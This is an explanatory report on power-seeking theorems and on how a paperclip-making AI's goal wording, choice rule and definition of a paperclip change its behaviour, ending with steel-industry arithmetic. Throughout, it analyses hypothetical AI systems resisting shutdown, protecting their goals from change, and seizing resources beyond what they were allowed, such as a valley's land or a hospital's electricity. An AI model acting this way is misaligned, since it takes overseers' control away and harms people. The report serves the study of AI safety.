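Turner and his co-authors did not claim to have proved that a superintelligence will seek power. Their agents see the whole state of the world and always act optimally, and their paper conjectures, but does not prove, that patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. According to *The Veto Variable*, Turner and Tadepalli obtained a similar result in 2022 for a broad class of decision-makers that someone can redirect from one goal to another. But Turner has argued that trained systems do not in general optimise the reward used to train them, which is a reason for caution in applying these results to them.

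### Regions and resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that uses resources, such as steel, electricity or land, which the later theorems about power do not mention. The model divides the universe into regions. At every step the agent assigns resources to the regions and acts in each of them. Some actions require particular resources, and some produce new ones. The agent adds up the utility of the final state of each region and picks the plan with the highest total.

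In "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals", Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares ask when an agent would leave a region alone if it did not care what happened there. They define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that yields new resources and returns any it borrowed. Building solar panels can be a cheap lunch because the panels eventually produce more energy than went into making them. If a cheap lunch exists and is compatible with an optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region. If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes them.

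An AI that cares about a region will still take its resources if they are worth enough to it elsewhere. Suppose that a paperclip AI can make 1 billion clips from what it has, and 1.2 billion if it also uses the resources of a valley where people live. If it places no value on the state of the valley, it strips it. If the difference between the best and the worst state of the valley is worth 150 million clips to it, it still takes the resources, because it gains 200 million clips elsewhere. It might leave them only if the difference is worth at least 200 million clips.

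Even an agent that cares a great deal about a region may change it. In the paper's toy example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of ones and zeros. The agent can burn a digit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a zero into a one. It wants as many ones as possible, with some regions counting for more than others. If a region counts for nothing, and there are enough zeros elsewhere, the agent burns every digit in it, or all but one. If the region counts for something, the agent turns its zeros into ones or burns them, leaving at most one zero. In either case, people who lived there and valued the original pattern would lose it.

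In this model, the agent leaves a region alone only if taking its resources would use up more than it gained, even when other regions are richer. Some writers have suggested that a superintelligence would ignore humanity because there is so much more energy in space, but in the model that energy would not by itself protect the Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that taking the Earth's resources would use up more than it gained. A square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and plants and other living matter hold about ten times that amount per square metre.

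The paper notes that its mathematical model is simple. The model assumes that the agent knows exactly what its actions will do and stands outside the world it acts on, and it handles powerful rivals only crudely. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems show only that an agent will sacrifice a region if it values the gain more than the region, not that real AIs would value human lives so little.

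### Why power often gives no ranking

Tarsney wanted a result that did not depend on regions or on rewards arriving step by step. His agent moves through a decision tree. At each branching point, either the agent chooses a branch or chance selects one with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in an outcome. A strategy for the whole tree gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

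Tarsney then considers a random agent, an expected utility maximiser whose utility function is drawn at random. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, must not rule out any utility function, and must have zero probability of producing an agent indifferent to everything. He distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A kind of power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

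Suppose that the only possible outcomes are paperclips, staples and nails. In a weak position, the agent has to accept an equal chance of each. In a strong position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving a quarter for each of the others. Every agent with a preference takes the strong position, whichever outcome it prefers, so convergence is absolute. Suppose a third position offers a choice between equal chances and one alternative that favours nails. Agents that like nails enough will choose this position over the weak one, and the rest will be indifferent. Convergence is then strict, meaning that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the third position but is not certain to.

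Tarsney suggests that survival is always at least strictly convergent, and usually absolutely convergent, assuming that a living agent could do nothing and get any outcome its death would bring about. Free information never narrows the range of outcomes the agent can obtain either, since the agent can ignore it. Money and energy may widen that range in every direction, which would make them absolutely convergent, though he thinks this involves a good deal of idealisation.

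These cases are easy because the wider range of options contains the narrower one. Convergence gets weaker when the wider range contains only a relabelled copy of it. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up leads to a lottery in which paperclips are more likely than staples, while going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries in which staples are more likely. The chance of nails is the same in all three. Going down offers more options, but only agents that prefer staples to paperclips would want either of them, so a random agent is equally likely to go up or down.

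Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then there may be no ranking of the resulting positions. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest, giving its favourite a probability of 3/12 and each of the others 1/12. An agent that likes nine outcomes and hates the tenth gets a utility of 1 from the first position and 11/12 from the second. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/9 from the first and 3/12 from the second. Which position a randomly drawn agent is more likely to choose depends on whether the draw tends to produce agents that like many outcomes or only a few. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions can predict the choice without such information.

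A paperclip maximiser could make so many clips in the best case that almost every other outcome is close to worthless by comparison. It would therefore choose the power to make its best outcome more likely over the power to avoid its worst one.

The ranking problem largely disappears when an agent can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser prefers any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. An agent may also accept large risks to get it. Suppose absolute power has a utility of 1, a failed attempt 0, and the agent's present position 0.6. The agent should try only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If its present position is worth 0.01, as it might be to an agent that is hard to please, any chance above 1 per cent is enough. Tarsney thinks convergence may be of little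 use for predicting what an AI will do in a world with many strong rivals, where nobody can get close to absolute power.

One agent can have power in his sense without taking any from others. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer to each other.

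### Gallow's weaker result

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* starts from a similar random draw but finds much less convergence. Its superintelligence, called Sia, has desires about every way the world could turn out, and each possible world gets its own independent random value. In a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two actions. With three or more actions, Sia is slightly biased towards those that leave less to chance. This is because an action with one certain result has the value of a single random number, which may be very high or very low, while an action with a hundred possible results has the value of an average, which usually lies near the middle and so is seldom the highest. In Gallow's example with three actions, Sia's chances of picking each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

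Two more biases appear when one decision leads to another. First, Sia is biased towards actions that allow more choices later, for the same reason as in the counting argument. If she can take a prize today or wait for a series of others, she compares today's prize with the best of the rest. Second, she is biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and later choose between prizes a and b, or change them so that she will certainly take a. She is then comparing the better of two random numbers with a third, and if all three are drawn from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

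Gallow found no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or better thinking. An action that leaves more choices open does not always make survival more likely. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Far more plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so if Sia chooses a whole plan in advance and has no other reason to prefer one, she is much more likely to play.

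Gallow and Tarsney disagree about survival because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney assumes that an agent that is alive and idle can obtain the same outcomes as a dead one. In Gallow's model, a world where the agent is idle differs from one where it is dead, and Sia, the agent in the model, may care about the difference. An agent that cares only about the number of paperclips would not care about it, so Tarsney's assumption suits that agent better.

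Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Similarly, an AI could be biased towards a harmful action and still be very unlikely to take it.

### Three claims and Dreamland

Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if the theorems show that power is useful for most goals, fears of catastrophe need two further claims. He calls the first part of Bostrom's thesis, the claim about usefulness, goal realisation. He calls the second part, that many agents would actually pursue the useful means, goal pursuit. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he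 hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

Turner's theorems show that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown and keep their options open. They do not show that such agents would cause a catastrophe, since an agent might behave this way in pursuit of a benign goal, such as saving whales.

Thorstad also doubts that the theorems identify a lasting danger. In the two-room example, he replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave the network. Each state represents a harmless process inside the machine, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do in either room, so by Turner's own theorem most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

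The counting formula gives the same result. Add a one-way door to the original choice between shutdown and staying on, with m harmless states behind it from which the AI can choose. The random draw now covers m + n + 1 outcomes, so going through the door is best with probability

m/(m + n + 1),

and staying at work is best with probability n/(m + n + 1). With 9 outcomes at work and no door, a random AI stays at work 90 per cent of the time. With 90 harmless states behind the door, it goes through 90 per cent of the time, stays at work 9 per cent and chooses shutdown 1 per cent.

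Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive answers. They can accept the result, but then engineers could remove the danger by giving every AI a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the 90 states are much alike and value them equally. The 90 states would then count as one, and the AI would stay at work with probability 9/11, or about 82 per cent. But this answer gives up the method of counting states that the shutdown result depends on. One could equally describe shutdown as 90 states, one for each place where dust might settle on the computer.

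The best reply is to accept this and give more weight to goals that are short to describe. GreaterWrong's entry on instrumental convergence calls a strategy convergent if it suits most goals that have a compact description. A goal that ranks 90 ways of counting sheep needs a long list, whereas "make as many paperclips as possible" is short and gives no reason to prefer one sheep to another. Many short goals concern the outside world, and an AI with such a goal can usually do more for it by staying at work. Turner and his co-authors allowed for this approach by noting that some reorderings of a reward function may be more likely in practice than others. However, "count sheep for ever" is also a short goal, and the conclusion now depends on which goals are likely, which the theorems do not settle.

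Dreamland would also be a less reliable remedy than the model suggests. In the model, its states last for ever and use no resources. A real computer counting sheep would need electricity and would stop if someone unplugged it. An AI that wanted to count sheep for as long as possible would therefore have reason to secure its power supply and prevent people from unplugging it before it entered Dreamland.

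Thorstad's other objection is harder to answer. An agent acts on the goal it has, and its behaviour need not depend on how many ways that goal could be rearranged. Thorstad would help an old lady across the street, though he could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. Most reorderings of the values he places on these four acts would make him a criminal, but this does not mean that he was ever close to becoming one. Similarly, an AI that has learnt human values reasonably well from training may be in no danger of having them reordered.

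Tarsney would answer that his theorem describes what to expect when we know nothing about an agent's goal, and he does not claim that future AIs will have random goals. Turner and his co-authors accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. How far the theorems apply to a real AI therefore depends on how closely its training controls its goals.

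### When the goal is paperclips

The paperclip maximiser's goal is already specified, so it doesn't need to be drawn at random. We can compare numbers of paperclips instead of calculating a probability of n/(n + 1). Suppose that shutdown would leave the world with 10 million paperclips. If even one of the outcomes the AI can reach by staying on has 11 million, it stays on, even if all the others have none. If it can reach a thousand outcomes by staying on but each has fewer than 10 million, it lets its owners switch it off. Dreamland doesn't attract it, however many states there are, because no paperclips are made there.

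Turner's results do not settle what this AI would do, because they apply to most goals and making paperclips may not be one of them. Tarsney proved that any agent with a preference, whatever its goal, will choose a position that widens its range of lotteries in every direction. The maximiser has a preference, so it will take more of any resource that helps with every outcome, if it gives up nothing to get it.

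An AI usually has to give something up to get resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model is the most useful for this case because it starts from a fixed utility function. The maximiser's utility function gives no weight to the people in the valley. The AI lacks the concern for other people and the law that keeps Thorstad from robbing banks, so only the prospect of losing clips could stop it from pursuing the valley's resources to a catastrophic degree. If those resources would make 200 million clips, the AI leaves the inhabitants alone when they could destroy 300 million by resisting, but takes the resources when they could destroy only 100 million.

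## How the wording of the goal changes what the AI does

The AI strips the valley because its goal has no upper limit and covers nothing except paperclips. An obvious remedy is to ask for less. Suppose the owners of the small factory, which makes about 10 million clips a year or 27,000 a day, can write the AI's utility function. They try five wordings: as many clips as possible, at least one million, exactly one million, as many as possible by Friday, and as many as customers will buy. Assume the AI follows each wording literally. Whether a capable AI would do what the owners meant instead is a separate question.

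An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible is the standard maximiser, and it keeps all five of Bostrom's instrumental goals. One likely result is what Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion, in which an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for its goal and so prevents humanity from achieving most of what it could have. He distinguishes this from perverse instantiation, in which the agent does what the words ask in a way that nobody wanted. The AI could bury a city under paperclips, but it could also bury it under the presses and power stations used to make them, so a goal with a harmless product can still be dangerous. In Bostrom's example, an AI told to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, converts the Solar System into computing hardware to find the answer.

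### A quota

If the goal is to make "at least one million" paperclips, the utility function gives 1 if the factory has made a million clips that meet the specification and 0 if it has not, so a second million adds nothing. One would expect the AI to run the presses for a little over five weeks and then stop.

Bostrom argued that an AI told to make a fixed number of paperclips would carry on working after it had made them. It could never be certain that it had succeeded, because a sensible reasoner never treats evidence as infallible. Its expected utility is its probability of success, which always stays a little below 1. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure. If it stops, its expected utility is 0.999. If it counts again by a different method, and so corrects nine in ten of its possible errors, it becomes 99.99 per cent sure and its expected utility rises to 0.9999. The gain is only 0.0009, but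 the AI values nothing else, so it has no reason to forgo it. A third count would gain 0.00009, and since each count leaves a tenth of the doubt, the doubt never reaches zero.

*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) makes the same point with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom. The broom's task is to fill one cauldron, and it gets no credit for extra buckets, but it keeps fetching water in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. According to *Mild optimization*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, an agent will use up all the energy in the universe if it can always get something it likes slightly better by using one more erg, a very small unit of energy.

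How much the AI uses depends on what it is unsure about. Suppose that one clip in a hundred is defective, at random. About 1,010,410 clips then give a 99.9 per cent chance that a million are sound, and some 65 more raise the chance to 99.99 per cent. The presses make those in under five minutes. Extra clips don't help if the counter is faulty, the specification was misread or the memory is corrupted. To reduce these doubts, the AI would want inspections, sensors and computing power, and it is much harder to say when it would have enough.

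If the goal is exactly one million paperclips, surplus clips count against it, so the AI stops production when it reaches that number. It may also destroy its clip-making machines so that nobody makes another by mistake. But it still has reason to count the clips, inspect each one repeatedly and build computers to work out what it might have overlooked. Bostrom considered a target of anywhere from 999,000 to 1,001,000 clips and found that it fails in the same way. With any of these quotas, the AI no longer wants unlimited wire, but it still has reasons to survive, think better and acquire resources.

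### What would make it stop

The argument relies on gains so small that almost any penalty would outweigh them. Suppose the owners subtract 0.0001 from the AI's utility for every recount. The first recount gains 0.0009 and is worth doing, but the second gains only 0.00009, so the AI stops after one. If they subtract one billionth instead, it stops after six. Making the penalty 100,000 times smaller adds only five recounts because each recount removes most of the remaining doubt.

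The owners do not have to choose the size of the penalty for using resources very carefully, but it must cover everything the AI might use. If it covers only the electricity on the factory's bill, the AI can still use the hospital's electricity without penalty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that acquiring resources may also take time, change the environment and provoke a response, and that any evaluation has to include those effects. Arbital warns that an AI that maximises will try to push a penalty for side effects as close to zero as it can, which may have strange results, and that it will exploit any flaw in how the designers measured the effects.

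A goal can give the AI a reason not to seize resources even if nobody writes in a penalty for doing so. Suppose the goal is to make exactly one million clips in each of the next ten years, and each successful year counts as 1. At the end of the first year, the AI could seize a data centre and raise its confidence in that year's count from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent, a gain of 0.00009. If the seizure carries a 1 per cent chance that someone shuts the AI down for good, the average loss over the nine remaining years is 0.09, a thousand times the gain, so the AI leaves the data centre alone. In the tenth year it has no future production to protect, so this reason disappears, and an AI that nobody could shut down would never have it.

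The owners could also keep the goal open-ended but make each further clip count for less. *Risk-Averse AIs*, from the research group Forethought, proposes training AIs so that extra money and computing power matter less to them the more they have. An AI whose utility is proportional to its resources, and which has an even chance of seizing the whole universe, will turn down any peaceful offer of less than half of it. If its utility is instead the square root of its resources, it will accept anything above a quarter, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5.

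### A deadline

Suppose the AI must make as many clips as possible between Monday morning and Friday evening. It can run the presses as they are for all five days and make 135,000. It can spend a day fitting parts that triple the speed, then make 324,000 in the remaining four. Or it can spend four days installing a line that is ten times as fast, then make 270,000 on the last day. It chooses the parts. If it had 30 days, it would install the faster line and make about 7 million clips, roughly three times as many as it would with the parts.

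A short deadline therefore removes the reason for long research programmes, new mines and space probes. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, noted that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil should both make building infrastructure less worthwhile than working on the task directly. But the AI still has reason to stay switched on until Friday and to take whatever it can use before then. It has no reason to care what happens after Friday, so it will run the presses until they are ruined, and a fine that arrives next week will not deter it from taking the hospital's electricity. The harm it can do depends on how much it can accomplish in five days, which for a superintelligence might be a great deal.

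Telling an AI to meet a quota "by Friday" has a different effect from telling it to do so "as soon as possible". Gallow points out that an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by hoarding resources. After delivering the milk, however, it could keep checking that it really had. A quota with a deadline should end the checking as well, because nothing an AI does on Saturday can change how many clips it made by Friday. But an AI that values nothing after Friday, and has no penalty for using resources, still loses nothing by acting on the slight chance that its clock is wrong and the deadline has not passed. Even a very small penalty for using resources would give it a reason to stop.

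### Customers

If the goal is to make as many paperclips as customers will buy, covering the Earth in them is a poor plan because most would go unsold. The AI needs buyers, so it has a reason to keep people alive and supplied with money. At first it behaves like a competitive manufacturer, keeping prices low and delivering promptly.

An AI told to sell as many paperclips as possible would sell them at a loss if that increased sales and it could get the money elsewhere. Suppose that each clip costs 1.5 cents to make, and that customers would buy 12 million at 2 cents or 20 million at 1 cent. A company maximising profit would charge 2 cents and earn $60,000, while the AI would charge 1 cent and lose $100,000. The AI would also have reason to raise demand. It might lobby for a law that every official document must carry a clip, or drive staple makers out of business. It might also set up companies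 that buy clips and throw them away, and if those companies counted as customers, it would no longer need human buyers.

*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a market could stop even an ordinary paperclip maximiser. The market is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which participants report what each outcome is worth to them. The mechanism selects the outcome with the highest total value and charges participants for the losses they impose on others. On this account, as production grows, further clips become worth less to the AI and stopping them becomes worth more to everyone else, until the mechanism selects a halt. But the standard maximiser values every clip equally, so further clips would become worth less to it only if the goal were worded to make them so. Others would still object more as production grew, though their opposition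 would stop production only if the AI could not ignore the mechanism.

### Good enough

All five wordings change the AI's goal, but it still chooses the plan that scores highest. The owners could instead change how it chooses. Satisficing means accepting any result that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon observed that people usually decide this way. A satisficing factory AI might stop searching as soon as it found a plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of producing a million clips.

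A satisficer accepts any plan that meets its threshold, which could mean running the presses for six weeks or seizing the world's steel industry. It has no reason to prefer the second plan, as a maximiser might, but it has no reason to reject it either. Bostrom pointed out that if the first plan the AI thought of were the one that maximised its chance of success, it would accept that plan and stop searching. If 1,000 plans meet the threshold and 10 of them are extreme, an AI that picks at random chooses an extreme plan 1 per cent of the time, whereas an AI that considers the most effective plans first may choose one every time.

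The AI's behaviour also depends on what the threshold applies to. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) described an AI that needs an expected total of nine paperclips and is satisfied once it is 90 per cent sure that it has built ten. A reader objected that a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ clips would satisfy it equally well, since the expected total is then ten. Giving no credit for clips beyond the ninth and having the AI maximise the expected credit would rule out that gamble. But the AI would then be a maximiser with a quota, and would again keep recounting its clips to become more certain that it had met the quota.

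Armstrong worried mainly that a satisficer able to rewrite itself could meet its threshold by becoming a maximiser. Another reader gave an example where it would have to. Suppose the AI's threshold is an expected nine clips, and it faces a coin toss. If it loses, it gets eight clips. If it wins, it is offered nine but can refuse them and get ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss it expects only 8.5, while a maximiser would hold out for ten and so expects nine. The satisficer can reach its threshold only by turning itself into a maximiser before the toss or by committing in advance to refuse the nine, as a maximiser would.

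Armstrong concluded that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, which seems too strong. As other readers replied, a satisficer that already expects to meet its threshold has no need to change, and it might avoid seizing power because modest requests meet less resistance. Still, nothing in its rule stops it from becoming a maximiser when that is the easiest available plan. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) adds a second step. The agent keeps its expected total within a target range, then uses safety and performance criteria to choose among the policies that achieve this. For the factory, the result would depend on how well the owners wrote the safety criteria.

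### Choosing at random among good plans

In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed having the AI choose its plan by a random draw. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her design, the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, which gives each plan a probability, such as the probability that a human manager would choose it. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected utility and keeps plans from the top of the ranking until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction f. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

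The plans it keeps have a total probability of f, and the draw has to raise that total to 1, so it multiplies each plan's probability by 1/f. All other plans fall to zero. If a human manager would choose a harmful plan with probability b, the quantilizer therefore chooses it with probability at most

b/f.

With f = 0.1, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times what that distribution would cause. A plan that one manager in a million would choose has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance, whereas a maximiser would choose it with certainty if it expected that plan to make the most clips.

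Suppose managers' plans would yield between 8 and 12 million clips a year, spread evenly. Copying a manager gives 10 million on average. A quantilizer with f = 0.1 draws from the plans yielding more than 11.6 million and averages 11.8 million. Reducing f to 0.01 raises the average only to 11.98 million but makes the limit on harmful plans ten times looser. *When to use quantilization* concludes that quantilizing is best when some fairly common actions do much better than the average, and plain imitation is usually better otherwise.

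A similar trade-off appears in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which studies an agent that pursues an imperfect stand-in, or proxy, for what people want. In its model, a capable enough agent that maximises the proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information. If designers limit the agent's capabilities enough, a much simpler proxy can still produce better results than people get today.

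The bound does not protect people if the base distribution is bad. If 5 per cent of managers would choose a harmful plan, a quantilizer with f = 0.1 may choose such a plan half the time. The agents analysed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) include quantilizers that treat all options alike, so drawing at random does not by itself prevent power-seeking. The bound also weakens over a series of decisions. If a disaster takes three bad steps and the AI makes a new draw for each, the sequence can become 1,000 (10 × 10 × 10) times as likely. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

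A quantilizer has one advantage over a satisficer. If the base distribution makes building a maximiser very unlikely, the quantilizer will rarely build one, however many clips that would bring. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its own rule when it improves itself or builds a successor, and asks where a trusted base distribution would come from. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a reply in Forethought's newsletter.

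Arbital recommends combining a small, clearly achievable goal, a penalty for side effects, and an AI that does not try too hard to achieve the goal or avoid side effects. In its example, an AI with all three restraints is asked to paint one car pink and might "just paint the damn car pink and then stop".

### What counts as a paperclip

Even if the owners settle on a quantity and a way of choosing, what the AI builds still depends on how its utility function defines a paperclip. The AI does not pick whichever definition is easiest to satisfy, because the function already contains one.

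If any clip-shaped object counts for one point, the AI can score more from the same steel by making smaller clips. An ordinary clip weighs about a gram, so a tonne of steel makes a million. Clips a tenth the size in every dimension weigh a thousandth as much, so the same tonne makes a billion. A gram of iron contains about 10²² atoms, so at a million atoms per clip it would make about 10¹⁶ clips, as many as 10 billion tonnes of steel would make at the ordinary size. The same reasoning leads to Yudkowsky's molecular shapes, if anyone could make them.

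If only the shape counts, the AI would not use ordinary steel wire. Manufacturers use it because it is cheap and springs back after bending, neither of which would matter. Carbon has more than four times as many atoms per gram as iron, and the AI could use almost any solid it could shape. It would need far less material for each clip, but it would also have a use for wood, soil and living things that a maker of steel clips would leave alone.

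If clips score for every second they last, as in the standard definition, there is a limit to how small they should be. Suppose that the AI has M grams of material and that a clip of m grams lasts T(m) seconds. The total is

(M/m) × T(m).

Halving the mass of each clip doubles the number of clips, so it raises the score only if each clip then lasts more than half as long. A clip whose wire is one atom thick breaks as soon as one atom moves, so it might score worse than a thicker one. If the AI instead scored clips by volume and gave large ones a bonus, it would make them as large as it could before their own gravity bent them out of shape. Even with ordinary clips, it could not pile up a planet's worth in one place, because the weight would crush those in the middle. The AI could still maximise the number of clips, but such limits determine what the maximum is.

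If the definition of a paperclip requires steel, the AI needs iron. Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, imagines a machine society with this goal. It would need extraordinary quantities of steel, better ways to extract ore, missions to other planets and the energy to power them, and its machines might consider making iron by fusing lighter elements. Arun also describes how the society could gradually lose the goal. Without a central authority to enforce it, one machine might save material by making smaller clips, and another might use slightly fewer resources for clips and slightly more for copying itself. The machines that copied themselves best would come to dominate, and clip-making might become a habit that slowly died out. Whether the smaller clips are an improvement or a form of cheating depends on whether the definition sets a minimum size.

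The owners might insist that every clip actually hold ten sheets of paper. Ten sheets of office paper weigh about 50 grams, fifty times as much as the clip, so the AI would become mainly a paper manufacturer and would need to acquire forests and pulp mills. If each clip only has to be able to hold ten sheets for a year, microscopic clips don't count and the AI needs paper only for testing. It needs a cheap, springy material in lengths of about ten centimetres, and steel wire is again a sensible choice.

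## Making paperclips with existing industry

An AI that had to make as many working steel paperclips as possible could start with the existing steel industry, which already produces far more steel than paperclip makers use. It could make enormous numbers of clips without inventing anything. But if it were patient, it would spend most of its early years building mines, steelworks and power stations, and would make very few clips.

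### From ore to clip

Iron ore is between 30 and 65 per cent iron. In a blast furnace, carbon from coke removes the oxygen from the ore, and a converter then burns off most of the carbon left in the metal. A mill rolls the steel into rod about 5.5 millimetres thick, and wire makers pull the rod through narrower and narrower dies until it is 0.9 millimetres thick and about 37 times as long. Less than three millimetres of rod therefore supplies the ten centimetres of wire in an ordinary clip.

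The US International Trade Commission described the remaining steps in 2023, when it reviewed the duties on Chinese paper clips. High-speed machines draw wire to its final size and wind it onto spools. Wedges on a rotary machine bend the wire in several places, and the clip is then separated from the wire and boxed. American producers told the commission that making clips takes little technology or capital. However, a machine set up for small clips needs considerable retooling before it can make jumbo ones.

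The commission converts weights into numbers of clips at 0.73 grams each. This seems to be an average over several sizes, since a clip made from ten centimetres of 0.9-millimetre wire would weigh only half a gram. At that average, a tonne of steel makes about 1.37 million clips. Producing steel from ore takes very roughly 20 billion joules per tonne, or 15,000 joules per clip, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for 24 minutes. Worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026) reports that the industry emits 1.92 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of crude steel, so the steel in a clip accounts for about twice the clip's weight in carbon dioxide.

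The United States imported 521 million clips in 2021 at an average of $3.60 per thousand, well below the cent or two apiece that the small factory charged in the earlier example. At that price, a tonne of clips is worth about $4,900. If steel costs $700 a tonne, the metal accounts for a seventh of this. The rest covers drawing, plating, bending, packing, transport and profit. An AI that wanted to make clips but had no need to sell them could skip the packing and perhaps the plating.

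### From one plant to the world's steel

The quickest gains are inside the plant. Running the presses all night, the plan that took the hospital's electricity, would raise output from 10 million clips a year to 15 million. The common No. 1 clip uses wire between 0.034 and 0.036 inches thick, and using the thinnest wire instead of the thickest saves 11 per cent of the steel. But a press can run for only 24 hours a day and its speed is limited, so tuning one plant cannot increase its output many times over.

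The standard maximiser values every paperclip in the world equally, so buying a competitor helps only if the AI would run the plant harder. It probably would, because much of the industry's machinery is underused. American paperclip imports fell by two-thirds between 2010 and 2021, and producers have blamed falling demand on offices using less paper. ACCO, one of the two remaining American producers, told the commission that it could return its Mississippi plant to an earlier, higher capacity if demand recovered. An AI that did not care about demand could do so at once.

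The paperclip trade uses very little of the world's steel. World exports of paper clips and similar office goods came to $273 million in 2021. Even if all of those goods had been clips at $3.60 per thousand, they would have numbered 76 billion and weighed 55,000 tonnes. The world's steelworks make that much steel in about 16 minutes. To make many more clips, the AI must redirect steel from other uses. SteelOrbis' *China dominates worldsteel's 2025 list of top steel-producing companies* reports that the largest steel company, China Baowu, made 124.76 million tonnes in 2025. That is enough steel for 171 trillion clips.

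World output was 1.85 billion tonnes in 2025, according to Jardim (2026), in *Global steel production declined by 2% in 2025*. If all of it became clips, the yearly ceiling would be

1.85 billion tonnes × 1.37 million clips per tonne ≈ 2.5 quadrillion clips,

or about 300,000 for every person alive. Losing a tenth of the steel in rolling and drawing would reduce this to 2.3 quadrillion. The ceiling has barely moved since, because output in the first half of 2026 was 0.7 per cent lower than a year earlier, as S&P Global reported.

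The AI could not reach this ceiling quickly, because bending so much wire would take about 250 million copies of the small factory. It also could not stay there for long, because steelmaking wears out excavators, ore trains, furnaces and power lines, which all contain steel. If every tonne of steel became clips, none would be left to replace this equipment, and clip production would fall. An AI that cared about more than the next few years would have to put some steel back into the industry and decide how much.

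### Why a patient maximiser makes few clips at first

The small factory's AI had 30 days and spent the first four installing a faster line. The same trade-off between making paperclips now and expanding capacity gives a simple rule when applied over decades. The calculation below is this report's own illustration, not a published forecast.

Take a production system that can spend its capacity either on making clips or on building more capacity. If it only builds, its capacity grows at rate a. The AI wants as many clips as possible by time T. At an earlier time t, the effort that would make one clip could instead add enough capacity to make a clips a year, and by the end that capacity would have made a(T − t) clips. Building is therefore better for as long as a(T − t) is greater than 1, and the AI should switch to clips at

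t = T − 1/a.

Suppose the system takes one year to double its capacity (its doubling time). Then a is about 0.69 and 1/a is about 1.44 years. With 20 years available, the AI expands its industrial capacity for about 18.6 years without making any paperclips, then makes them for the remaining 17 months. By then its capacity has grown about 386,000-fold, so it makes as many clips in those 17 months as the original plant could have made in 557,000 years. A plant that never grew would have made only 20 years' worth, so building first yields roughly 28,000 times as many clips. If the original plant could make 10 million clips a year, the AI ends up with 5.6 trillion instead of 200 million.

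The result is very sensitive to the doubling time, as the same calculation shows for other rates over the same 20 years:

| Doubling time | Years before it starts making clips | Clips, compared with a plant that never grows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 14.2 | 3.4 times |
| 2 years | 17.1 | 54 times |
| 1 year | 18.6 | 28,000 times |
| 8 months | 19.0 | 19 million times |

The definition of the goal matters less. In the standard definition, each clip scores for every second it lasts, so clips made early are worth more. With a doubling time of one year, this makes the AI switch to making clips only 1.44 years sooner. The risk of losing the plants also has little effect unless it is large. A 10 per cent chance each year of losing everything except the clips already made brings the switch forward by about six weeks. The AI should make clips from the start only if that chance reaches 50 per cent,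 which cancels the yearly doubling.

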